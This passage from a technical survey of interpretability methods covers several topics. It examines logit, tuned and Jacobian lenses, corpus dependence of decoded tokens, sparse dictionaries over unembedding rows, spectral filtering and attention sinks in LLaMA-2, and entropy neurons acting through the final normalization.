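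These gaps overstate what the lens misses, because Nadaf scores the two methods on different runs and by different rules. A steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five, but the lens must rank the answer's first token immediately. The first-letter task is especially lenient, since a model that just repeats the word "cat" has produced a "c".

The 5.6% for capitals also comes from layer 32, the last one, where the lens shows the model's next-token distribution, so it can't have missed a token the model was about to produce. Even with steering, the top-ten rate for capitals peaked at 7.8%. If that maximum includes the last layer, either most of the correct answers must come later in the generated text, or the count used the wrong version of the token, since tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

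In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the lens found the colour of an object on 1.2% of unsteered prompts and on 91.8% after steering. The state may not have favoured the colour before steering, so the 1.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the lens missed anything.

Nadaf's check with a tuned lens left 13 of 14 gaps open (the difference from the ten above is unexplained). The check is also weaker than it sounds, because its lens only rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. Unlike the full matrix of Belrose and colleagues, it can't undo a rotation.

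A better test compares decoders on the same unsteered states. Nadaf trained a small two-layer network to predict the answer from the hidden state, tested it on unseen words, and trained a second network on shuffled answers as a control. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the answer was among the network's top ten predictions 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens, so the lens missed information in the hidden state. The network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases overall.

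Nadaf calls the other five invisible to every decoder tried, but three of them concern object colours, where the test can't succeed because there are so few colours that a top-ten list covers nearly all of them. The network scored 82–88% on this task, and its control scored 88–99%.

When Nadaf decoded the function vectors themselves, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy gave fragments such as "aber" and "oman". Correct outputs made up between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, so anyone judging the vectors by their decoded tokens would have rejected ones that worked. The same vector has to work for France and for Japan, so it can't contain either capital as the answer, though it could have raised the logits of capitals in general. The result fits Nadaf's view that the vector acts as an instruction that later layers carry out.

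### Information in the scores

Even where the top tokens carry little information, their scores may carry more. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?*, using three models that process images and text. They showed each model a scene with three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the scene contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear classifiers to recover other facts about the scene from the hidden state, from tuned-lens scores and from the final logits.

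The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how much each level retains. The last column gives the average error in the number of background objects.

| Input to the classifier | Target's colour | Target's shape | Target's size | Error in object count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance or baseline | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| tuned-lens scores of two tokens at every layer | 62% | 93% | 81% | 1.13 |
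| the two top final logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| as many final logits as there are tuned-lens scores | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |

The scores of the two answer tokens at the final layer contain almost no information about colour, but their scores across all layers can be used to predict it well above chance. A table of the top token at each layer would show only some variant of "Yes" or "No".

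A few dozen final logits reveal the colour as well as the hidden state does. This is less surprising given that each logit is a measurement of the same normalized state. If no singular value of $W$ is zero, the full list of logits determines that state. The unembedding therefore discards very little, and most of the loss comes from keeping only the names of the top few tokens.

The question often mentions the target's colour, so a classifier could pick up the colour from the text instead of the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated attributes that the question mentioned from those it left out, and could still recover the latter, though less accurately. They selected tokens by their highest logit over the whole training set, whereas a user of a commercial model typically sees only the top 20 tokens for each query. When they simulated that restriction, accuracy on colour fell from 85%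 to 45%, still well above chance. These classifiers show that the information is available, but they don't show whether the model uses it to answer.

### A lens built from average effects

Both studies used decoders that aim at the next token. The Jacobian lens targets concepts that the model might put into words at any later point. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute it from derivatives. They measure how a small change to the hidden state at one position would change the final hidden state at that position and at later ones, then average over positions and over 1,000 texts similar to pretraining data:

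$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each layer adds its update to the state, so for $t' = t$ the derivative is the identity plus the response of the later layers, which the logit lens leaves out. In the rotated toy model of the previous section, where later layers turn the state back by 90 degrees, $J_\ell$ would be that rotation, and the lens that uses it would give "cup" its 55%. For later positions, the derivative has no identity term and includes only effects that attention carries forward.

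Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens never trains on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that when the model needs an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, which is consistent with its training on those predictions. They consider even the logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for finding such steps. The logit lens agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers but is less reliable earlier. In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise.

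Their main tests, on Anthropic's Claude models, are interventions. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider", but "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. Each token has a lens direction, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. When the experimenters swapped the state's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

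The "spider" direction might have worked only because it partly encoded "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

They also derived directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, from average hidden states on prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates fixed to keep later layers from rebuilding the concept there.

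This is much stronger evidence than a readable token list. Some of the advantage arises because the lens selects directions by their average effect on output, but that makes it harder to explain why a direction found for "ant" affects "6". The small share of variance also shows that a token list leaves out much of a state.

Other experiments show that a decoded concept may play no part in the model's task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

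The model can also have and use information that doesn't appear as a token in the lens. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, it gave the right count and numbers did appear.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these lens-readable representations to the part of brain activity that people can describe and reason with. The intervention results do not depend on that comparison.

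### Tokens that change with the fitting text

When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its middle layers decoded to the English "big" as well as the Chinese answer. An intervention that swapped the English directions for "big" and "long" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

The swap shows that the direction matters, but not that "big" is the right name for it, because the name depends on the text used to compute $J_\ell$. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed one Jacobian lens from 100 English texts and another from 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese-fitted lens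 ranked "伦敦" (London) first.

For Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted each lens a second time, on different texts in the same language. The table shows how often two lenses disagreed on the top token.

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66–70% | 64–65% |
| two English fits | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| two Chinese fits | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

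Text sampling can't explain the first row. In Qwen, the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, and tripling the number of texts hardly changed this. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin script across the layers, while the Chinese-fitted lens gave mostly Chinese. This split became less common with 300 texts, so it might become rarer still with the 1,000 that Gurnee and colleagues use.

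So we can't tell which language a model computes in from the language of the decoded tokens. A ridge-regression decoder related to the tuned lens also depends on the corpus it is fitted to, with up to 94% disagreement between versions fitted to English and Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* uses the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to a corpus, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but the problems from the previous section still do.

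### Splitting the rows into shared features

"London" and "伦敦" have different rows in the unembedding matrix, but the rows may have much in common. To measure this, He and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each row from a few of them:

$$w_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + r_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is a dictionary direction, or feature, $z_{t,i}$ is how much of it token $t$ uses, and $r_t$ is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. The SVD has only $d$ directions, and a token generally uses all of them. In the main experiments, the dictionary has 32 times as many, and a token uses at most 256.

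If $u$ is the state that a lens passes to the unembedding, the gap between two logits splits exactly:

$$z_A - z_B = \sum_i (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\, d_i^\top u + (r_A - r_B)^\top u$$

On a prompt about a programmer who files a report after a crash, the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". This difference is the sum of 20.43 from the features and −0.06 from the remainder, and the largest contributions come from features for software defects. In a text about insects, other features of the same row contribute more to the score for "bug".

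He and colleagues tested the method on 8,009 logit differences in six models. Without the remainder, the features gave the correct sign 93% of the time, with a median error of 10%. Keeping only the 256 directions along which the rows vary most, which are the largest singular directions of the centred but unfolded matrix, gave the correct sign 78% of the time, with a median error of 75%. Distinctions between particular tokens evidently depend on much more than those directions, though the comparison favours the dictionary because it can use a different set of 256 features for each token.

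One test of meaning used the contributions to work out which sense of an ambiguous word a text intended. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per sense reached 90% accuracy, compared with 41% for features selected using shuffled labels. A simple classifier on the whole decoded state reached 96%, so the features organize information that was already available.

The method shows that some of the disagreement between lenses is a matter of translation. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. For example, one feature contributed most to both "London" and "伦敦". In the other cases, the main features also differed.

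The dictionary doesn't remove the dependence on the corpus. The overall patterns of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.98–0.99 between two fits in the same language, but only about 0.70 between English and Chinese fits. The features also change with the dictionary's size and its random starting weights, so two equally good dictionaries can explain the same score differently. In one Gemma-4 model, replacing the unembedding with its reconstruction kept the top token on only 33% of states, even though the reconstruction captured most of the variance in the rows. A feature's contribution to a lens score is calculated from the readout, so it can't show that later layers use the feature.

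### Frequent words in text embeddings

The singular directions of $W_U$ sometimes help separate uninformative tokens from informative ones. A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and search engines compare these vectors to find similar texts. Wu and colleagues decoded embeddings taken from language models' final hidden states and mostly found common words and punctuation. For a short text about the logit lens, Mistral's top tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and".

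These tokens are reasonable predictions, even though they don't describe what the text is about. Training shapes the final state to predict the next token, which is often "the".

As the section on the matrix described, frequent tokens seem to depend on both ends of the spectrum. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the middle singular directions of the embedding $e$:

$$\tilde e = \sum_{i=l}^{r} v_i\,(v_i^\top e)$$

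Even the mildest setting removes half of all directions. After filtering, Mistral's top tokens for the same text included "hidden", "activation" and "lens". A later section covers related filters inside a running network.

The filter also improved results on 49 datasets that test embeddings on tasks such as search, classification and clustering, which is stronger evidence than a more readable list alone. With ECHO, a method that repeats the text and takes the embedding from the second copy, the average score rose from 46.0 to 52.6 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 53.5 to 57.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.2 to 56.1 for Mistral-7B. Llama still scored 56.6 with only an eighth of its directions. The original embedding therefore contained information about the text that the common words had obscured.

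Shortening the vector doesn't explain the gain. In Qwen, dropping half of the ordinary coordinates made the embedding worse than no filtering, and removing the middle singular directions gave the worst result. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values worked better than removing those with the largest. But the gain may not be specific to word frequency. Embeddings from language models tend to resemble one another whatever the text, and removing a shared component would make them easier to tell apart even if that component had nothing to do with frequent words.

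### Checks before a decoded token counts as evidence

The checks a decoded token needs depend on the claim being made. To argue that a state lacks some information, one should train a classifier on the same states and compare it with a control trained on shuffled labels. The test needs enough possible answers for the classifier and the control to differ. It also helps to check the scoring at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's output, using prompts that the model answers correctly with its first token. If the correct token doesn't rank first there, the scoring has an error.

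A claim that a state contains a concept should still hold when the lens is refitted on new text from the same source, and then on text in another language or on another subject. The difference between the first two fits shows how much variation to expect by chance. For the plain logit lens, decoding unrelated texts at the same layer shows which tokens appear regardless of content. When the claim is about which language the model computes in, prompts whose answers are digits or proper names are another control. He et al. found no split between scripts on prompts where the expected token is the same in both languages.

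To show that the model uses the concept, an experimenter has to predict the new output, then change the concept in the hidden state. Changing the model's answer from 8 legs to 6 is more convincing than making the correct answer less likely, which almost any damage can do. The experiment should use the task that the claim is about, because a direction can affect one task and not another. The direction for "Spanish" determined which author the model named but not the language in which it continued the passage.

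## Removing singular directions inside the network

The bottom band, the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values, barely affects the logit lens's output, but later layers need not use a hidden state the way the unembedding does. Cancedda tested whether the band matters inside a running model by deleting it from LLaMA-2 one layer at a time. The hypothesis was that a model could keep long-range information in these directions, where it would hardly disturb next-token prediction. The experiments pointed instead to one large vector at the first position of the text.

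### Spectral filters

Cancedda used the pretrained LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. For each model, Cancedda sorted the singular directions of $W_U$ by singular value and split them into 20 bands of equal size. The 13B model has 5,120 directions, so each band has 256. A spectral filter keeps the top $k$ bands of a vector $h$ and deletes the rest:

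$$\Phi_k(h) = \sum_{i \,\le\, kd/20} v_i\,(v_i^\top h)$$

With $k = 19$ the filter deletes only the bottom band, and with $k = 20$ it changes nothing. Cancedda built the same filters from the input embedding matrix, along with a milder filter that deletes only what lies in the weakest bands of both matrices.

Cancedda applied the filters to the output of a single MLP, before the model added it to the hidden state, to test what that component contributes. Cancedda also filtered the hidden state after a complete layer, to test everything the model had computed up to that point. In both cases the remaining layers ran as usual. As a control, Cancedda deleted the same number of directions from a random perpendicular basis.

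The measure of damage is the average loss on 405 English web prompts totaling 13,268 tokens. The prompts average about 33 tokens, so long-range information can have little effect on the loss.

### MLP layers that write into the bottom band

Before running anything, Cancedda projected the weights of attention heads and MLPs onto the singular directions to see which of them each component can read from and write to. The components vary widely, and some can write mostly into the bottom band.

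Large output weights in the bottom band don't guarantee that the model relies on that output. The MLP at layer 0 of the 13B model has such weights, but its contribution to the bottom band hardly mattered. When Cancedda filtered the MLP's output, the loss recovered steadily once the filter kept about 40% of the directions.

The MLP at layer 3 behaves differently. The loss stays high until the filter includes the bottom band, so even keeping 95% of the directions is not enough. The milder filter also does more harm here than random deletion. In the 13B model, filtering the MLPs at layers 0 and 3 has a far larger effect than filtering any other MLP. Cancedda also found MLPs like the one at layer 3 at layer 1 of the 7B model and at layers 2 and 8 of the 70B model.

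Filtering the hidden state after layer 3 of the 13B model raises the loss sharply, even when the filter deletes few directions. This filter remains more harmful than random deletion up to about layers 20 to 25. After that, the model no longer depends on the deleted content in the same way.

### Attention sinks

An attention head scores each position it can attend to and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, so the weights sum to one even when no position is relevant. Xiao and colleagues (2023) observed that models then put their attention on the first token, which in LLaMA-2 is a beginning-of-text marker, and called such a token an attention sink. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

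Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 30 other tokens a score of 2. The first token then receives 93% of the attention. If its score dropped to 2, the other tokens' share would rise from 7% to 97%, and the head would copy a mixture of their content into the current hidden state. Attending to the first token, the sink, keeps the head from adding much to the hidden state only if the head copies little from that token. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that heads copy little from sink tokens in the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B. These tokens have very long hidden states but much shorter value vectors, which hold the content that heads copy.

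In the 13B model, Cancedda traced the sink to the MLP at layer 3. At the first position, this MLP adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the bottom band. The vector stays until the last few layers erase it and write the prediction for the token after the marker. In the 70B model, the vector forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8.

This vector also affects the logit lens at that position. Because it is long but hardly moves the logits, it acts like a higher temperature after normalization and should flatten the decoded distribution. A flat distribution there would come from the vector that attention heads use, not from the model's uncertainty about the next token.

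### The swap experiment

Deleting the bottom band changes the state at every position, so the damage could come from the first token or from all the others. Cancedda separated the two by exchanging the deleted part between texts instead of discarding it. If $P$ projects onto the directions that a filter would delete, and $h'$ is the state at the same layer and position in another text, the new state is

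$$\hat h = h - P h + P h'$$

The swap doesn't change the first position, because its state is the same in every text. That position always holds the same marker token, and no position can attend to later ones, so the rest of the text can't affect its state. Every other position receives content from the wrong text.

The loss drops steeply once an ordinary filter spares the bottom band. This drop disappears with swaps, so exchanging the bottom band does no special damage. The drop returns when Cancedda filters only the first token. Cancedda concludes that the bottom band's main function is to make the attention sink possible.

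There is strong evidence that the model needs the vector at the first position, but weaker evidence that the other positions hardly need the bottom band. The swap gives those positions realistic content from another text, which is a milder change than deletion. Deleting the band everywhere except at the first token would have tested this more directly.

The experiments also don't show that the vector has to lie in the bottom band. A random filter of equal size removes about 5% of a typical state's squared length, while deleting the bottom band removes nearly all of the first token's state. The two changes have equal numbers of directions but very different lengths. If training had put the same vector elsewhere, deleting it there might have done just as much damage. The bottom band is a sensible place for it, because a large vector there interferes little with the logits, but that is an explanation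 after the fact. (Cancedda also saw more damage than from random deletion when filtering after the final layers. Xu repeats that comparison with changes of equal length, which a later section covers.)

Whether Cancedda centred the matrix should matter little. Subtracting the average row can't make the matrix amplify any direction more, so every direction in Cancedda's bottom band also has little effect on the centred logits. Centring can push at most one more singular value below any threshold, and the band contains 256.

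### Keeping the sink and deleting the directions above it

If removing the sink causes most of the damage, a filter that keeps it should be able to delete much more. Cancedda's sink-preserving filter keeps the top $k$ bands and the bottom band, and deletes everything between them. With $k = 14$, it deletes bands 15 to 19, a quarter of all directions. Applied after layer 12 of the 13B model, it raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 nats, and so the perplexity from 11.8 to 15.5. Cancedda repeated the experiments on 117 code samples and on the 7B and 70B models, and reports that they support the result.

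Text generated with the filters shows the same contrast. For a prompt about bear watching in Alaska, the 13B model produced strings of letters and numbers when the milder filter, set to keep 90% of the spectrum, removed part of the sink after layer 3. It wrote coherent sentences about grizzly bears when 10% of the directions were deleted but the sink was preserved. Cancedda suggests that without a sink, attention heads copy too much from earlier tokens and the text becomes repetitive. There are only a few samples, though, and deleting 10% of random directions after layer 3 also made the model repeat itself.

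The increase in loss therefore doesn't follow the ranking by singular value. At layer 12, deleting the five bands just above the bottom band raises the loss by 0.27 nats, while deleting the bottom band with its sink raises it much more. A compression method that discards the lowest-ranked directions first would start with the ones whose removal at this layer hurts LLaMA-2's predictions most.

The middle of the spectrum may still be useful. The filter acts only once, after layer 12, and the 27 layers after it can write into the deleted directions again. Removing these directions from every layer would be a much more severe test, and Cancedda proposes that kind of compression as future work. The text embeddings in the previous section also improved when Wu and colleagues kept only the middle directions, so these directions can carry information about a text's topic even if losing it temporarily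 does little harm to next-token prediction.

### Later evidence on the first token

More recent studies also find that the first token acquires an unusually large vector early in the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the vector emerges abruptly in one layer and then keeps its direction, much like the vector from layer 3 of LLaMA-2 13B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why this happens so reliably at the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention there reduces to a fixed linear transformation, which turns the state towards a direction that the MLP amplifies. Nearly all the models tested produce the large vector at the first position, whichever token is there.

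The beginning marker has an effect apart from its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the token at position 16. In LLaMA-2 7B, the first position's sink score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and a sink also appeared at the marker's new position.

These findings support Cancedda's account of how the sink forms, but they concern the vector's size and origin, so they don't establish that it lies in the bottom band of $W_U$ in other model families. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked at a more closely related question in Gemma-2-2B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at layer 25 into features, and found that only 0.4% of the features had more than a fifth of their input weight in the last ten singular directions. Three quarters of that 0.4% were active on more than 10% of tokens. Some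 of these features affect the model's confidence, and Sun and colleagues speculate that others carry the sink signal, but they did not test this.

The link may also depend on the architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) cites studies in which sinks and very large activations often occur together but differ in geometry and function. It also cites work in which a learned gate after the attention step greatly reduces attention to the first token. If Cancedda's explanation is right, deleting the bottom band at the first token should do much less damage in a model with such a gate.

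### Other heavily attended tokens

Cancedda looked for further sinks among tokens that receive a lot of attention from many later positions. Excluding the first token and the earliest layers, 12,236 of 404,748 combinations of token and layer (3%) in the 13B model met the criteria. From about layer 13, these states had an unusually large component in the bottom band relative to the rest of the state. For tokens in general, the average ratio of that component's length to the length of the rest stayed below 0.75.

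Yet their cosine similarity with the first token's state was close to zero, as it was for other tokens. Their states point in different directions within the band, so they may have a different function. Cancedda found only a correlation, did not intervene on these tokens, and left open whether they are sinks.

Wong and colleagues found additional sinks that do resemble the first token. In DeepSeek-14B, some tokens with little meaning look ordinary until layer 22, where an MLP turns their states towards the first token's direction. Each token then remains a sink for 2 to 22 layers, depending on how long the new vector is. Such late sinks appeared in several Qwen families but not in Llama-3.1.

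This doesn't settle the status of the tokens in LLaMA-2, because Wong and colleagues identified sinks by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token, which excludes the kind of token Cancedda described. They also compared directions with the first token's state, not with the singular directions of $W_U$.

### What the bottom band does at other positions

Removing a function that only some predictions need could barely change the average loss on short texts. To test for such a function, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, so that a model could predict the second half only by copying the first. They swapped the bottom band between sequences at the same position, in four consecutive layers at a time, and restored each state's original length. They left the first token unchanged throughout.

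In Qwen3-8B, swaps that started between layers 4 and 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. General damage to the model can't easily explain the Qwen result, because swapping a set of middle directions raised the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount but left copying largely intact.

Kuleshova and colleagues also used passages with altered facts. One passage names Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, although the models learned in training that it was Paul Hogan. Here they shuffled the bottom band among the positions of a single text, again leaving the first position in place. The table shows how often a model preferred the answer in the passage (NQ-Swap and ConflictQA) or, for factual questions without a passage, the correct answer (Cities), with the shuffle at layers 20 to 23.

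| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Bottom band shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shuffle impairs the use of the passage but not the recall of facts. A plausible wrong answer that appears in neither the passage nor the model's memory gained about as much probability as the remembered answer, so the shuffle doesn't specifically favour remembered answers. Increasing the weight of the bottom band made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the effect reversed when the increase was large.

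Cancedda's swap result can still be correct for average loss. In most of the layers that Kuleshova and colleagues tested, changing the bottom band also had little effect on the loss for ordinary text. But the average effect can be small even if the effect is large for the minority of tokens that a model has to copy from earlier text. The bottom band therefore seems to do more than maintain the attention sink, at least in Qwen3-8B.

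The matched control also gives a rough measure of how much the middle of the spectrum matters. In Llama, outside the last four layers, Kuleshova and colleagues had to swap between 760 and 1,636 middle directions to raise the loss as much as swapping the 205 bottom-band directions did. This comparison again matches the rise in loss and not the length of the change, so each bottom-band direction may have more effect simply because the states extend further along it.

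Kuleshova and colleagues then used the bottom band's share of the hidden state's length to detect answers that the source text does not support. Across three models on a question-answering dataset, this share scored between 0.72 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A baseline that measures confidence from the model's output probabilities did only slightly worse, scoring between 0.67 and 0.75.

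How the bottom band supports copying remains unknown. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that it carries signals that direct attention heads. Late sinks could explain part of the difference between the two models, since Wong and colleagues found them in Qwen3 but not in Llama-3.1. If these sinks also lie in the bottom band, swapping or shuffling it would move them to the wrong positions even when the first token is left intact. Repeating the experiment without altering any token whose state resembles the first token's would show whether the bottom band carries information about the context or only more sinks.

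## Neurons that set the model's confidence

A few neurons in the last layer also add long vectors along the bottom singular directions. This changes the model's confidence but has little effect on which token is most likely.

A neuron is one unit of an MLP. Its activation is a number that depends on the text, and its output weights are a fixed vector with $d$ entries. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output weights by its activation and adds the results to the hidden state. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain.

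### Long output weights with little effect on the logits

In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed last-layer neurons in GPT-2 whose output weight vectors were unusually long but seemed to favour no particular token. They suspected that these neurons add a constant bias to the hidden state. Wes Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons in 2024. Raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than raising those of other neurons did, so the team named them entropy neurons. How they worked remained unclear until Stolfo and colleagues studied them.

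To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compare the length of a neuron's output weights $w$ with the variance of its effect on the logits:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_t^\top w}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the row of token $t$ in the folded and centred unembedding matrix, and the fraction is the cosine similarity between that row and the neuron's output weights. A low variance means the neuron moves all logits by nearly the same amount, a shift that the softmax cancels. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons have output weights with a large norm but a very low variance.

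This is puzzling because weight decay penalizes long weight vectors, so training should shrink them unless they reduce the loss. These neurons can't reduce the loss much by raising the logits of particular tokens.

### The effective null space

GPT-2 Small's hidden state has 768 dimensions, and the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around index 755. The matrix therefore maps about a dozen directions in the hidden state to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues call the space these directions span an effective null space, and found that the output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely within it.

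The way they selected the neurons partly guarantees this. Without the division by row length, the variance for output weights of length 1 would be

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top w)^2$$

This can be small only if the neuron writes mostly along directions with small singular values. The selection does not guarantee that the singular values drop so sharply, or that any neuron whose output weights have a large norm writes to the directions beyond the drop.

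It is also surprising that a model with only 768 dimensions for scoring 50,257 tokens barely uses some of those dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly sets some coordinates to zero during training and so encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the hidden state. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was larger for roughly the ten smallest. This supports dropout as a cause of the null space, but they compared only one pair of models and examined the matrices, not the number of entropy neurons in each model.

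In other models, Stolfo and colleagues define the null space as the 1% of singular directions with the smallest singular values, even if the spectrum has no sharp drop. "Null" is therefore a matter of degree. Xu finds that changes in the wider band of directions with small singular values affect predictions disproportionately.

### How extra length lowers confidence

To show the mechanism, we add a third coordinate to the four-token example from the section on algebra. The unembedding ignores this coordinate because each token's row has a zero there, so the row of "cup" becomes $(3, 0.5, 0)$. The hidden state starts at $(1, 1, 1)$, and an entropy neuron adds 4 to the third coordinate. The last column shows what would happen if the final normalization, here RMSNorm, kept dividing by its old scale.

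| | Before | After | After, with the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 5) |
| Normalization divides by | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Logit of "cup" | 3.50 | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| Logit of "glass" | 2.50 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| Logit of "car" | −2.50 | −0.83 | −2.50 |
| Logit of "idea" | −3.50 | −1.17 | −3.50 |
| Probability of "cup" | 72.9% | 51.3% | 72.9% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.86 | 1.51 | 0.86 |

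The extra length divides every logit by 3, which has the same effect as setting the temperature to 3.

The same mechanism can make a model more confident. If the neuron subtracted 1 from the third coordinate instead, the state would get shorter and all logits would grow by 22%. Whether an entropy neuron raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on the state's existing component along the neuron's direction.

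### Testing the route through the normalization

If this explanation is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its effect when the normalization's scale can't respond to it. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation $n$ with its average $\bar n$ over many texts. The last hidden state changes from $h$ to

$$h' = h + (\bar n - n)\,w$$

They measured the absolute change in the loss in two ways. The total effect uses the normalization as the model would compute it for $h'$, while the direct effect keeps the scale from the unchanged state $h$. Leaving out LayerNorm's learned weights and offset, which folding takes care of, the two quantities are

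$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(W\tfrac{h}{s(h)}\right) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(W\tfrac{h'}{s(h')}\right)\right|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(W\tfrac{h}{s(h)}\right) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(W\tfrac{h'}{s(h)}\right)\right|$$

where $s$ is the number that the normalization divides by and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the actual next token.

The test on GPT-2 Small used 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons, the total and direct effects were nearly the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. Across the whole layer, the neurons that wrote most strongly into the null space also depended most on the scale.

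The pattern appears in every model family tested, but its strength varies. The scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect (measured as $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$) in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect remains when the scale is fixed.

The two routes can work against each other, so these percentages aren't strict shares of the total effect. Suppose the change in scale raises the loss by 0.3 and the direct route lowers it by 0.1. The total effect is 0.2 and the direct effect is 0.1 in size, which gives 50%, even though the scale's effect is three times as large as the direct one. Still, the difference between entropy neurons and random ones is large enough to support the proposed mechanism in GPT-2.

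In a separate experiment on LLaMA-2 7B over 4,000 tokens, ablating the entropy neurons changed the entropy of the output considerably but rarely changed the most likely token.

### What lower confidence costs and saves

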